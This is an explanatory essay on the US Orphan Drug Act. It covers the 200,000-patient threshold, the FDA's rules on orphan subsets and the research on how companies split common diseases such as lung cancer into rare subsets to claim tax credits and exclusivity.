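# Orphan indication splitting and the capture of orphan drug incentives by blockbuster drugs

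## The Orphan Drug Act's rewards and its 200,000-patient test

The Orphan Drug Act is a 1983 United States law that rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the country, administers it. An "orphan" drug is one that no company wants to adopt because too few patients would buy it. A disease now counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, a limit called the prevalence threshold.

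Critics of the Act mostly accept that developing drugs for rare diseases needs support. They object that companies also collect the rewards on drugs for common diseases, by dividing those diseases into rare subsets, and on best-selling drugs that also treat a few rare conditions.

### Why small markets go unserved

The economic case for the Act rests on fixed costs. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) points out that the cost of developing a drug and getting it approved depends little on how many people will take it. A rare disease can even cost more to study, because patients for trials are harder to find. But revenue grows with every patient. A company invests when the profit it expects from sales, adjusted for the risk of failure, exceeds the cost of development. At similar prices, a drug for a disease with 5,000 patients is much less likely to meet that condition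 than one for a disease with 5 million.

Before 1983, few companies tried to develop drugs for rare diseases. Bagley and colleagues count 10 drugs for orphan conditions approved in the US in the preceding decade. Kesselheim (2010), in *Innovation and the Orphan Drug Act, 1983-2009*, goes back to 1967 and finds 34 approved drugs that would have qualified under the Act.

Congress encouraged companies to develop orphan drugs by both lowering their costs and raising their profits. The main reward on the cost side is a tax credit for clinical trials, which test a drug in people. The credit covered 50% of trial costs until Congress cut it to 25% in the 2017 tax overhaul. Bagley and colleagues report a Treasury estimate that companies claimed $2.3 billion that year. Since 1997 companies have also been exempt from the fee that the FDA charges to review an application, which was almost $500,000 in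 2001. The FDA also awards research grants, but these are small. According to its *Orphan Products Grants Awarded*, the agency received 66 applications in fiscal 2026 and funded six new trials, at about $16.5 million over four years.

Orphan exclusivity can raise a drug's profits by barring the FDA, for seven years, from approving another company's version of the same drug for the same approved rare-disease use. In *The Orphan Drug Act Implementation and Impact* (2001), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services judged exclusivity the most powerful of the incentives. This is largely the view of the law's heaviest users, because most of the 36 drug companies the office interviewed were chosen for holding several orphan designations. Small firms in particular valued exclusivity because it helped them raise money from investors.

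The value of exclusivity depends on the drug's patents. A company with a strong patent running for another twelve years gains little from a seven-year ban on copies. Originally only unpatentable drugs could have exclusivity, but Congress extended it to patentable ones in 1985. Bagley and colleagues cite a study in which exclusivity outlasted every patent for 50% of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 through 1994, but for only 18% of those approved between 2005 and 2014. That suggests the reward has lost value on average, though some of the later patents may be weak enough for a competitor to get around.

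### One drug's path through the system

Firdapse treats Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome (LEMS), a rare autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles. The company behind a drug like this starts by asking the FDA for orphan designation, a pre-approval decision that the drug is intended for a rare disease and qualifies for the Act's incentives. The FDA's rules, in the *Orphan Drugs* part of the Code of Federal Regulations (1992), require the company to describe the disease and the proposed use, give a medically plausible reason to think the drug could help, and document how many people in the United States have been diagnosed with the disease. Since 1988, companies have had to request designation before applying for marketing approval.

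Laboratory results, animal studies and early clinical experience can be enough to get a designation, without proof that the drug works. Companies want the designation early because the tax credit starts on that date. It also lets them compete for a grant. The company then runs its trials, claiming the credit as it spends. If the results are good, it applies for approval, and the fee waiver takes effect. A different part of the FDA judges whether the drug is safe and effective, and the office that grants designations has no formal role in that decision.

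Exclusivity begins on the day of approval. A rival may still sell a different drug for the same disease, and the FDA may approve a rival's version of the same drug if the rival shows that it is clinically superior, which usually means safer or more effective. The FDA can also approve a rival's version when the first company cannot make enough of the drug.

The dispute over Firdapse was about the scope of exclusivity. The FDA approved the drug for adults with LEMS, then approved another company's product with the same active ingredient for patients aged 6 to 17. Firdapse's maker, Catalyst, sued. As the law firm Cooley recounts in *Better Late Than Never?* (2026), a district court found the statute's phrase "same disease or condition" ambiguous and deferred to the FDA. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit disagreed in 2021, reasoning that Congress could have tied exclusivity to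 the approved use but had worded the statute differently. Early in 2026, Congress rewrote the clause to match the FDA's practice. In *The Evolving Global Landscape for Orphan Drug Exclusivity* (2026), the law firm Sidley expects the agency to keep granting broad designations while limiting exclusivity to the specific indication (a use stated on the drug's official label) that it approves. A company can therefore hold a designation for a whole disease but exclusivity for only part of it.

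Most orphan designations, unlike Firdapse's, have not led to an approval. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* reports that 5,468 of 6,576 designations (83%) had not, although some of those drugs were presumably still in trials. Companies can claim the tax credit even for drugs that fail, but they get exclusivity only for drugs that reach the market.

### From a profit test to a patient count

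The original 1983 law did not include the 200,000-patient figure. It defined a disease as rare if it occurred so infrequently that a company had "no reasonable expectation" of recovering the cost of a drug from US sales. Herder (2017), in *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?*, stresses how demanding this test was, since a disease had to be rare enough for the market to neglect it. Herder also recalls that witnesses before Congress had pleaded for other kinds of orphan products, including vaccines and drugs for poor countries. The bill's sponsors settled on rare diseases partly because they feared that a lack of agreement would defeat the bill.

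The profit test lasted about a year. According to Kesselheim, it ended because the FDA found it difficult to assess and manufacturers did not like showing the government their internal financial projections. In 1984 Congress redefined a rare disease as one affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The inspector general's report describes the number as "an arbitrary ceiling based on the estimated prevalence of narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis", two diseases that Congress evidently wanted to include.

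Congress kept the older test as an alternative. A company whose drug treats 200,000 people or more can still win designation by showing that it cannot reasonably expect US sales to cover its costs. But according to Herder, nearly all of the more than 2,000 designations that companies obtained between 1983 and 2011 relied on the patient count. Companies probably prefer that test because they can cite published estimates of a disease's prevalence instead of disclosing their finances.

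An outsider can check a patient count against medical literature, whereas a sales forecast comes from the company that benefits if the forecast is low. Bagley and colleagues concede that the count gives officials a clear rule, even though the profit test was closer to the decision companies face. But replacing the profit test with the count reversed the burden of proof. According to Herder, the FDA went from requiring evidence that a drug was commercially unviable to assuming it whenever there were few enough patients.

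The 200,000-patient threshold has not changed since 1984, while the US population has grown by more than 90 million. Population growth alone makes the threshold stricter, because a disease that affects a constant share of people may come to exceed it. Higher prices and finer divisions of disease have had the opposite effect.

### When few patients are enough

A subsidy works when it changes what a company does. Suppose a drug costs *C* to develop, the company expects a profit of *V* from selling it, and the Act's rewards are worth *S*. The rewards change the company's decision only if *V* is less than *C* and *V* + *S* is more than *C*. If *V* already exceeds *C*, the project is inframarginal, meaning it would have gone ahead anyway, and the subsidy only changes who pays for it.

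Suppose two drugs each cost $400 million to develop, half of it for clinical trials, and each treats a disease with 50,000 patients. The first company expects to earn $320 million from sales. It would lose money without help, but a 50% credit on its trials returns $100 million and makes the project worthwhile. At today's 25% rate, the credit returns $50 million, so exclusivity would have to add more than $30 million in profit. The second company can charge more and expects to earn $900 million. It would have developed its drug anyway, but it receives the same credit because its disease has the same number of patients.

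High prices make the second case realistic. Herder notes that manufacturers routinely charge $100,000 to $200,000 per patient per year for orphan drugs. At those prices, 5,000 to 10,000 patients, or 2.5 to 5 percent of the 200,000-patient threshold, bring in $1 billion a year. In 2001 the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that one treatment for Gaucher's disease, an inherited enzyme deficiency, could cost more than $300,000 a year. The office nonetheless recommended no changes to the law, partly because the diseases targeted by drugs given orphan designation in 2000 had about 73,000 patients on average, well under the limit. That average does not show that companies needed the Act's incentives to develop the drugs. The office later found that drugs with high spending under Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, had often qualified for the incentives.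 Congress has since added a further benefit by exempting some orphan drugs from Medicare price negotiation.

Large sales do not prove that a drug was inframarginal, however. A company decides whether to invest years before it knows whether the drug will work or what insurers will pay, and a project that looked hopeless at first can become a great success. The 1983 law allowed for this by judging each drug on the facts at the date of the request. Determining whether a drug was inframarginal requires knowing what the company expected at that time and what it would have done without the Act, which sales figures do not show.

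The 200,000-patient test can also wrongly exclude drugs. A treatment for a common disease may be as unprofitable as one for a rare disease if its patients are too poor to pay for it, but its maker can seek orphan status only through the seldom-used cost-recovery route.

### How much is at stake, and two ways around the count

Orphan designations rose from an average of 59 a year in 1983–2002 to 235 a year in 2003–2022, with a peak in 2017, according to *Trends, lag and characteristics of rare disease drug approval in the USA*. For 2025, Zheng, Wagner and Campbell, in *Clinical Development Landscape and Characteristics of Rare Diseases in the U.S*, counted 389 designations in the FDA's database, for 195 conditions. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 23 of the 46 novel drugs the agency's drug center approved in 2025 (50%) had orphan designation. Kesselheim cites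 an earlier count in which orphan drugs made up 17% of approvals in 1984–1988.

A successful law would produce growth on this scale, but so would a law that paid for projects that companies would have pursued anyway. Many of the drugs are new. Bagley and colleagues report that half of all orphan drugs approved in the United States were the first of their class, a much higher rate than among other drugs. Doubts about the law mostly concern two practices that let a drug with a large market pass a test meant for drugs with small ones.

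In indication splitting, which critics call salami slicing, a company seeks approval for narrow parts of a wider use, so that each part has fewer than 200,000 patients although the whole disease has more. The FDA accepts such a part only if some property of the drug makes the drug unsuitable for the remaining patients. Two approvals from 2025 show how different orphan drugs can be. Forzinity is the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a rare and life-threatening disease that affects the heart and muscles. Hyrnuo treats lung cancers with particular mutations in the HER2 gene, which are a small portion of a common cancer. Drug companies hardly neglect lung cancer as a whole, though Hyrnuo may be a good medicine and expensive to develop.

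In serial designation, one drug receives several orphan designations, each for a different disease or subset, and the FDA applies the threshold to each separately, whatever the total number of patients. Its rules expressly allow requests for new uses of drugs already on the market. Novartis's cancer drug Gleevec, for example, won approval for seven rare diseases between 2001 and 2006, five of them in 2006. Partial orphan drugs have both rare and common uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act* (2024) cites a study that found 100 of them among the 491 novel orphan drugs approved between 1990 and 2022.

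Some new orphan designations still go to drugs already on sale. Zheng and colleagues counted 389 designations for 2025, of which 328 went to treatments the FDA had not approved. The other 61, or about one in six, went to approved treatments. The company selling an approved drug has already paid to develop the molecule and may have earned that money back several times over. It may still need an expensive trial to find out whether the drug works in another disease, and Bagley and colleagues accept that some of those trials would not happen without government help.

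## Dividing a common disease into orphan subsets

A company can legally bring a drug for a common disease under the 200,000-patient threshold in two ways. It can argue that some of the patients have a distinct, rare disease. Or it can accept that they all have the common disease but show that its drug is suitable for only some of them, who then make up an orphan subset.

The first argument is mainly about whether the disease is distinct. The FDA considers four factors together: the disease's cause and development, its course, its prognosis and its resistance to treatment. If the agency agrees that the disease is distinct, the company does not have to explain why other patients should not take the drug, as it must to claim an orphan subset.

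### Where one disease ends and another begins

The FDA's *Orphan Drug Regulations* (2013) treats pneumonia in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disorder that clogs the lungs with thick mucus, as a different disease from the pneumonia that other people catch. A company developing a pneumonia drug for cystic fibrosis patients therefore counts only those patients. The drug would still be eligible for orphan status even if it might work equally well against ordinary pneumonia.

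The FDA considers stage 1 and stage 4 breast cancer one disease, even though stage 4 has spread to distant parts of the body and is much harder to treat. Breast cancer as a whole has more than 200,000 patients, so a company with a drug for stage 4 has to show why patients at earlier stages should not take it.

The two stages of breast cancer seem to differ in prognosis and resistance to treatment at least as much as the two kinds of pneumonia do. The FDA did not explain why it separates the two kinds of pneumonia but not the two stages of breast cancer. One plausible reason is that stage 1 breast cancer can progress to stage 4, whereas ordinary pneumonia never turns into cystic fibrosis.

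The FDA has since classified breast cancer that has spread to the brain as a distinct disease from breast cancer, according to *Orphan Drug Designation*, its web page listing how it classifies certain diseases. Everyone with that condition has stage 4 disease, so although a company cannot get a designation for stage 4 breast cancer just by naming the stage, it can get one for the stage 4 patients whose cancer has reached the brain. There may be a good medical reason for this, since many drugs do not pass easily from the blood into the brain.

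Disease categories also change with the science. The FDA's *Orphan Drug Designation Webinar Script*, which advises companies on their applications, says the agency once treated lymphoma as a single disease. It later separated Hodgkin's disease from non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, then divided non-Hodgkin's lymphoma by the type of cell involved. Now it recognizes every type of lymphoma in the World Health Organization's classification as its own disease. Researchers had good grounds for these distinctions, and companies did not have to invent them, but each division reduced the number of patients a company had to count.

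Sometimes the FDA combines groups instead. It treats ovarian, fallopian tube and primary peritoneal cancer as one disease. If a drug treats a symptom regardless of its cause, the FDA may also count everyone with that symptom. For example, multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, can cause holes in the bones. If a drug repairs such holes in any patient, the FDA may count all patients who have them, including those without myeloma. Similarly, for pancreatic enzymes given to people with cystic fibrosis, it may count other people whose pancreases are failing.

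Cystic fibrosis patients can count as a separate group when a drug treats their pneumonia and as part of a larger group when it treats their digestion. This is defensible because the FDA assesses the disease in the context of the specific drug, so a company cannot always tell from a medical textbook which patients it will have to count.

### From "medically plausible" to the 2013 definition

For two decades, the FDA's rule on subsets was very short. The *Orphan Drug Regulations* (1992) required a company developing a drug for only some of the people with a disease to provide "a demonstration that the subset is medically plausible". During the public consultation, one commenter asked for examples that would help companies recognize salami slicing, and another asked how an applicant could demonstrate plausibility. The agency declined both requests, saying that every decision would depend on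 its facts and that examples could mislead.

By 2011 the FDA had reviewed more than 3,350 designation requests under its 1992 rules. In *Orphan Drug Regulations* (2011), a proposal to amend those rules, the agency concluded that applicants were misreading "medically plausible" to mean any group that a doctor could recognize. Some had requested designation for a cancer of a particular grade or stage without a plausible argument that the drug would be unsafe for everyone else with that cancer. Others had counted only the people eligible for their clinical trial.

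In 2013 the FDA dropped the phrase and defined an orphan subset by the drug's properties. The drug may be appropriate for the patients in the subset, but its use in the remaining patients must be "inappropriate owing to some property(ies) of the drug". The FDA gave three examples of such properties:

- Toxicity. A drug may be too dangerous for patients who could take something safer, but reasonable for those whom the safer drugs do not help or who cannot tolerate them.
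- Mechanism of action. An antibody that attacks a particular protein on tumor cells is of use only to patients whose tumors carry that protein.
- Previous clinical experience. Completed trials may have shown that the drug has no significant activity in, for example, patients with high-grade tumors. Patients with low-grade tumors could then form a subset.

The agency also listed grounds that it would not accept on their own. A company cannot define a subset by who is eligible for its trial, by its plans to study only certain patients, or by the grade or stage of a cancer. It also cannot use price, because it could then make a drug so expensive that few patients would get it and count only those patients.

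Besides the cost of the rewards, the FDA worried that letting companies choose the narrowest possible group would give them a reason to study the drug only in that group, even when other patients would benefit. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, argues in The Incidental Economist's *Thinking straight about orphan drugs, Part 5* that if companies seek approval for one subtype at a time, fewer trials will test whether a drug works for the disease as a whole, and many patients who could benefit may never receive it.

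### Whether the FDA raised the standard

The FDA insisted that it was clarifying its existing practice and that the new wording would not narrow eligibility. BIO (2012), a biotechnology trade group, doubted this and wrote that the proposal seemed to create "an altogether different standard". Herder also describes the 2013 rule as requiring stronger evidence from companies, though he welcomes the change.

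The 1992 documents give the FDA some support. When a commenter asked the agency to refuse designation for drugs that doctors would obviously use in common diseases, the FDA replied that it would reject a "counterfeit" indication, which it described as an artificial subset of the drug's potential users. That is close to the 2013 test because it compares the proposed group with everyone who could use the drug. But it was one of dozens of replies in the preamble, and the regulation used only the words "medically plausible". The FDA's decisions may have changed little in 2013, even if companies lost arguments that the old wording had seemed to allow.

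Industry's main objection was that companies would have to prove a negative. To win designation for one group, a company would have to show that its drug would not help another, which it might never have intended to study. BIO warned that this could take more research than showing the drug was safe and effective in the chosen group. It also objected that the FDA might refuse designation because of hypothetical uses, even though doctors can explore new uses of any approved drug. Another commenter argued that research on a clinically distinct subgroup could be worth encouraging even if the drug might also help a larger group.

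The FDA answered that the showing "need not necessarily rise to the level of 'scientific proof'". This is a significant concession because companies often apply before they have tested the drug in many people, when they seldom have trial results for the patients they want to exclude. They can instead argue from the drug's mechanism, which is easiest when the drug targets a biomarker, a measurable feature such as a genetic mutation. The FDA confirmed in 2013 that biomarkers could define orphan subsets, as BIO had requested.

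But a sound biological argument can still be wrong. If the company runs its trials only in patients with the biomarker, those trials will not show whether the drug also works in patients without it. The FDA would have to learn that from another study, perhaps years after the company started claiming the tax credit.

It is hard to tell from outside how strictly the FDA applies the rule. In a webinar script, the agency warns applicants that requests for orphan subsets "are not commonly granted" and that some companies do not realize they are asking for one. For example, a company might request designation for moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. The FDA would generally treat the disease as traumatic brain injury of any severity, unless some feature of the drug limited its use to moderate to severe cases. Herder, however, thinks the number of biomarker drugs with orphan status suggests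 that the 2013 rule, or the FDA's application of it, may be inadequate.

For many years the FDA also made an exception for children. If a disease was common overall but had fewer than 200,000 patients under 17, a company could get a designation for children alone, without showing that the drug was unsuitable for adults. The agency granted such designations for ulcerative colitis and HIV, among other diseases. It started doing so when companies rarely tested their drugs in children and no law specifically encouraged them to.

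Congress later required companies to study many new drugs in children but exempted drugs with orphan designation. As the FDA interpreted the exemption, a company with a designation for pediatric ulcerative colitis could seek approval for adults without studying the drug in children, which the designation did not require either. The FDA called this "a kind of loophole" in *Clarification of Orphan Designation of Drugs and Biologics for Pediatric Subpopulations* (2018) and said it did not expect to grant more such designations, though companies kept the ones they already had. Children can still qualify as an orphan subset if the drug is unsuitable for adults, or as patients with a distinct disease if theirs differs from the adult form.

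### A disease with 600,000 patients

Suppose 600,000 people in the United States have been diagnosed with a chronic bowel disease, and a company has a new drug for it. If the company could divide the patients however it liked, it could create four groups of 150,000, each under the orphan threshold, and four designations would cover every patient.

Suppose first that a quarter of the patients, or 150,000, carry an altered form of a receptor in the gut. If the drug acts only on the altered form, it should do nothing for the other 450,000 patients, so the carriers are a good candidate for an orphan subset. The company cannot create a subset by enrolling only carriers in its trial if the drug also acts on the unaltered form.

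Many real biomarkers would fall in between. The drug might help 60% of carriers and 20% of other patients. The company would probably fail to justify a subset based on clinical experience, because the FDA's example involved a drug with no significant activity in the excluded patients, and this drug helps one in five of them. The company would have a better case if the drug also had serious side effects, because a 20% chance of benefit might not justify the risk for non-carriers.

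The company also has to show how many carriers there are. If published estimates of the share range from 25% to 35%, the number of carriers is between 150,000 and 210,000. The FDA says it generally accepts the highest figure, so the request would fail unless the company could explain why that estimate was wrong.

Suppose the company chooses the 150,000 patients with the most severe disease. If the drug reduces inflammation in both mild and severe cases, this group is not an orphan subset, for the same reason that moderate to severe brain injury is not. But suppose the drug causes a dangerous infection in one in 50 patients. People facing major surgery might reasonably accept that risk, but people who control mild symptoms with a safe pill should not. The severe group could then qualify, because the drug's toxicity rules out its use in the other patients.

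Finally, suppose that 90,000 patients cannot tolerate the standard treatment. The FDA does not treat unmet need as a reason to define a disease more narrowly, even though these patients may need a new drug more than anyone else with the disease. The decision depends on whether the other 510,000 patients could take the new drug. If it is as safe as the standard treatment, they could, and the request fails. The 90,000 can form a subset if the drug is so toxic that only people without an alternative should use it.

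The more toxic drug gets the subsidy because the Act is meant for drugs with small markets, and the company can hope to sell the safer drug to all 600,000 patients. But a company may not expect to win many patients from an effective standard treatment, particularly a cheap one. The safer drug would then have a small market but still not legally qualify for an orphan subset.

The outcome changes again if the company can show that the 150,000 severe patients have a distinct disease, perhaps one that has a different cause, progresses faster and resists the usual drugs. If the FDA agreed, the company could get orphan designation for the drug that reduces inflammation in everyone, even though it would also help the other 450,000 patients. A company with a widely useful drug therefore gains more from a new disease category than from the subset rule, under which a drug's usefulness outside the subset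 is a reason to refuse designation.

### How many orphan drugs treat biomarker subsets

The best-known count comes from Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017). *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* lists the drugs that the FDA approved with orphan designation from 2009 through 2015, excluding diagnostic products, and identifies those approved based on results in patients with a particular genetic variant or other test result. Of 229 new drugs, 84 (37%) had orphan designation, and 13 of those 84 were for biomarker-defined groups.

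Eleven of the 13 were cancer drugs, and they made up 28% of the 39 cancer drugs approved with orphan designation. The clearest example is non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. About 5% of cases have a rearranged ALK gene, and three drugs for these patients were approved during the period: crizotinib (Xalkori), ceritinib (Zykadia) and alectinib (Alecensa). All three had orphan designation, although lung cancer as a whole is far too common to qualify.

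The figure of 13 probably overstates how many drugs got their status by dividing a common disease. Two of the 13 treat cystic fibrosis, which affects only about 40,000 people in the United States. Chronic myeloid leukemia and medullary thyroid cancer, which account for one drug each, are also well below the threshold. Drugs for these diseases could have qualified without any biomarker. That leaves at most nine drugs, or about one in nine of the orphan drugs in the study. They treat lung cancer, melanoma and chronic lymphocytic leukemia.

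The study leaves out subsets based on toxicity, so it does not capture every kind of splitting. Even so, it is consistent with preliminary results that the FDA reported in late 2016. Those results suggested that subsetting was not behind the jump in orphan designations, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Disease 'Subsetting' Not Driving Jump In Orphan Designations, US FDA Says* (2016).

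Biomarker drugs may well have become more important since then. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, counted approved orphan uses rather than new drugs, so one drug could appear several times. They found 814 approvals between 2011 and 2023, of which 43% were for cancer. Cancer approvals rose from an average of 16 a year in 2011–2016 to 37 a year in 2017–2023, and large companies held three-quarters of them. Many of these approvals were for cancers that are rare in their own right, so the figures set only a loose upper limit on splitting in cancer. Ding and colleagues identify the FDA's acceptance of biomarker subsets as a growing difference from Europe, where regulators have approved almost none.

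### Does a small biomarker market need a subsidy?

Defenders of these designations can point out that the market is small. A drug that blocks the product of a rearranged ALK gene does not help the 95% of lung cancer patients without the rearrangement. The company did not choose that limit to pass a legal test. It faces much the same problem in recovering its costs as a company whose drug treats a rare disease with the same number of patients.

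Kesselheim and colleagues reply that such a drug may be profitable without orphan incentives. They found that biomarker drugs took a median of 4.6 years to go from the first human trials to the application for approval, compared with 6.9 years for cancer drugs without orphan designation in another study. The main trials were small, with a median of 225 patients receiving the drug. All of them measured an early sign of benefit, such as tumor shrinkage or better lung function, rather than whether patients lived longer. Short, small trials cost less, so a company needs fewer sales to recover its investment.

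The evidence on prices supports critics less. The median monthly price, in 2014 dollars, was $9,897 for biomarker-based orphan cancer drugs, $12,764 for other orphan cancer drugs, and $8,701 for cancer drugs without orphan designation. Kesselheim and colleagues infer that companies charge what the market will bear, regardless of what a drug cost to develop. But at similar prices, a biomarker drug earns much less than a drug for a common cancer, so it has to cost less to develop.

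Some biomarker drugs brought in a lot of money. Crizotinib had US sales of $438 million in 2014. At the study's estimated price of $11,589 a month, that equals the revenue from only about 3,150 patients taking the drug for a full year. The biomarker group in the invented bowel disease is almost 50 times as large. Other drugs in the study sold much less, such as ceritinib, which treats the same type of lung cancer and brought in $31 million in the year of its approval.

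As with other orphan drugs, whether these needed the subsidy depends on what their makers expected, not on how well they sold. Suppose a company must spend $300 million to find out whether a biomarker drug works, and would earn $2 billion if it did. If the chance of success is one in five, the expected return is $400 million and the company should go ahead without a subsidy, but if the chance is one in ten, the expected return is only $200 million and it should not. The study did not measure how likely each drug had seemed to succeed, so it is unknown how many of the 13 needed the Act, which matters for any estimate of how much splitting is waste.

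Kesselheim and colleagues also argue that the market often does not stay small. About half of the drugs had won approval for at least one further use by January 2016. All eight cancer drugs approved before 2014 also had at least one off-label use, meaning one not on the drug's label, in the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which insurers consult when deciding what to cover. The researchers did not measure how often doctors prescribed the drugs for those uses.

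Later uses of a drug do not necessarily show that the original subset was artificial. The guidelines supported ceritinib for certain soft-tissue tumors, including some with an ALK rearrangement, but this did not imply that it would help lung cancer patients without the rearrangement. The reason for the subset still held, although the drug had more potential patients than the lung cancer count included.

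Kesselheim and colleagues therefore suggest counting patients by the drug's target. A drug aimed at ALK would qualify only if fewer than 200,000 people had the relevant mutation across all types of cancer. The three lung cancer drugs would probably still qualify, because ALK rearrangements are rare. The change would matter more for a target such as HER2, a protein found in excess on some breast, stomach and other tumors. Bagley notes that Herceptin, which targets HER2, has orphan status for stomach cancer but not for breast cancer, because too many breast cancer patients are HER2-positive. If the FDA counted the two groups together, Herceptin would not qualify for either.

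## Telling better targeting from relabelling

A company that seeks orphan designation for only some patients with a common disease may have a drug that suits only those patients, or it may want the Act's rewards for a drug that would help everyone with the disease. The FDA often cannot tell which is true, because the company knows more about the drug than the agency does.

*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) is the main attempt to measure how much splitting is artificial. It gives the example of Spheramine, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Parkinson's is too common to qualify for orphan status, but the FDA granted that status to Spheramine for late-stage patients, who numbered fewer than 200,000. The company, Titan Pharmaceuticals, may have known that the drug would help other Parkinson's patients too. If so, it could claim the tax credit on trials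 in late-stage patients and later sell the drug off-label to the rest.

Yin offers this only as a possibility because outsiders rarely learn what a company believed about its drug. The study instead looks across more than a thousand diseases for patterns that artificial splitting would produce but better targeting would not.

### Drugs on a circle

In Yin's model, the patients with a disease are spread evenly around a circle, and each drug sits at one point. Patients at that point get the drug's full benefit, and those farther away get less because it suits them less well. Everyone takes the nearest drug, and companies keep adding drugs until another one would be unprofitable.

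Developing a drug has a fixed cost, and FDA standards stop companies from lowering it by making a worse drug. In small markets, the number of drugs is therefore proportional to √(*θ*/*c*), where *θ* is the number of patients and *c* reflects the cost of development.

Yin treats the tax credit as cutting *c* in half. This halves the smallest market that can support a drug and raises the number of drugs in markets that already had some by about 41%. But the credit applied only to trials, which Yin puts at about two-thirds of the cost of development, and it covered half of what they cost. That would cut total costs by a third and raise the number of drugs in those markets by about 22%.

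In the model of splitting, a company chooses how many patients to include on the label. It can seek approval for a group just small enough to qualify for orphan incentives and sell to everyone else off-label. But a narrow label loses the company some sales, because it isn't allowed to advertise off-label uses and has to wait for doctors to hear about them, and insurers might not pay for them.

### When splitting pays

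In simplified form, a company splits a disease when

*sC* + *E* > (1 − *d*)*M*

Here *C* is the cost of the drug's trials and *s* is the share of it that the tax credit returns. *E* is the value of exclusivity and the fee waiver. *M* is the profit the company would earn from patients outside the narrow label if the label included them, and *d* is the share of that profit it keeps through off-label use. The left side is what the company gains from a narrow label, and the right side is what it loses.

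Yin's own model leaves out *E* on the grounds that exclusivity did little for patented drugs. The rule above also assumes that the FDA accepts the subset and that trials cost the same under either label.

Suppose the trials cost $200 million, the tax credit covers 50% of that, and exclusivity and the fee waiver are together worth $20 million. The rewards then total $120 million. Patients outside the narrow label would bring in $300 million in profit if the label covered them. If doctors prescribe the drug to them freely and the company keeps 70% of that profit, it loses $90 million, which is less than the rewards, so splitting is profitable. If insurers refuse most of these prescriptions and the company keeps only 30%, it loses $210 million and should seek the broad label.

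The table adds a much larger market and today's 25% credit, which lowers the rewards to $70 million. All the numbers are invented.

| Profit from patients outside the label | Share kept off-label | Profit lost | Split at a 50% credit? | Split at a 25% credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 70% | $90 million | Yes | No |
| $300 million | 30% | $210 million | No | No |
| $1.5 billion | 70% | $450 million | No | No |
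| $1.5 billion | 96% | $60 million | Yes | Yes |

A large market normally discourages splitting because the company has more sales to lose. But a company that could keep all its off-label sales would lose nothing by splitting, and the Act would then subsidize trials for common diseases as well as rare ones.

If the drug does nothing for patients outside the subset, *M* is zero, so the company always gains by claiming the rewards. But this is better targeting, not abuse, because the drug's market really is small.

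Artificial splitting can have two different results. Suppose the drug in the first row of the table costs $400 million to develop, including its trials. If the company expects to earn $500 million with a broad label, it would develop the drug without a subsidy, so splitting the disease is pure relabelling. At a 50% credit, the government gives up $100 million in tax, but the company is only $30 million better off, because the narrow label costs it $90 million in profit. Some patients outside the label may also go without a drug that would have helped them.

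Now suppose the company expects to earn only $380 million with a broad label. Without a subsidy, it would abandon the drug. With a narrow label, it earns $290 million from sales and $120 million from the rewards, so it goes ahead. The Act has produced a new drug, though one with a larger market than Congress meant to subsidize. Yin calls subsidies for relabelled trials "pure waste" and argues that these new projects should not get the incentives either. Subsidizing them is less wasteful than subsidizing relabelled trials, however, because patients get a drug that would not otherwise exist.

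### What companies did after 1983

Yin started from a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases published by the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a patient group. The list dates from soon after the Act and has hardly changed, so it leaves out diseases that companies might have defined later to qualify. Of these diseases, 1,023 stayed below 200,000 patients throughout the study, 148 stayed above, and six crossed the threshold. Yin used trade publications to count the new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 through 1994, separating trials for a whole disease from trials for a qualifying subset, such as stage III or IV melanoma.

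The Act seems to have done much of what Congress intended. New trials for the long-recognized rare diseases rose by 68% after 1984, beyond any change in the more common diseases. Yin later published this part of the work in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008). The Pacific Research Institute (2017), a think tank, quotes the published increase as 69%.

The increase varied with how many patients a rare disease had. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, new trials rose by about 167% in the first three years, but later the increase was only about 40% and no longer statistically significant. Yin infers that companies were mostly finishing drugs they had previously shelved. For diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, new trials were still more than 200% higher after seven years. The tax credit may have done less for the smallest markets because it lowers costs without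 increasing sales. But the estimate for the more common diseases relies on only seven of them, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

The splitting rule predicts that artificial subsets will be uncommon in diseases that are already rare, because companies can get the rewards there without giving up any patients. They should be most common in diseases just above 200,000 patients, where a narrow label excludes few people, and become less common as the market grows.

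#### Diseases that crossed the threshold

Yin's most direct evidence comes from the six diseases that grew past 200,000 patients during the study: multiple sclerosis, Sjögren syndrome, HIV/AIDS, end-stage kidney disease, interstitial cystitis and Paget's disease of the bone. After they lost orphan status, new trials for the whole diseases fell by about 28%, and new trials for qualifying subsets rose by about 285%. One would expect this pattern if companies had started dividing the diseases to keep the credit.

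Only three of the six diseases had subset trials, so the estimated 285% increase depends on those three. One of them was AIDS, which accounted for 25 of the 32 new whole-disease trials for the six diseases in 1990. AIDS research was growing quickly, and researchers may have had good medical reasons to study particular groups of patients. Without AIDS, the estimated increase is almost as large, but it is based on only two diseases and is only weakly significant.

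#### Diseases that were already rare

The comparison between rare and common diseases gives weaker support. Trials for subsets of common diseases did not grow significantly faster than trials for subsets of rare ones. From 1984 through 1994, Yin counted 239 subset trials and 771 other new trials for the common diseases, or 31 subset trials for every 100 others. For the rare diseases, the counts were 126 and 795, or 16 for every 100. Companies divided common diseases about twice as often, but they also divided many rare diseases, which already qualified for the incentives.

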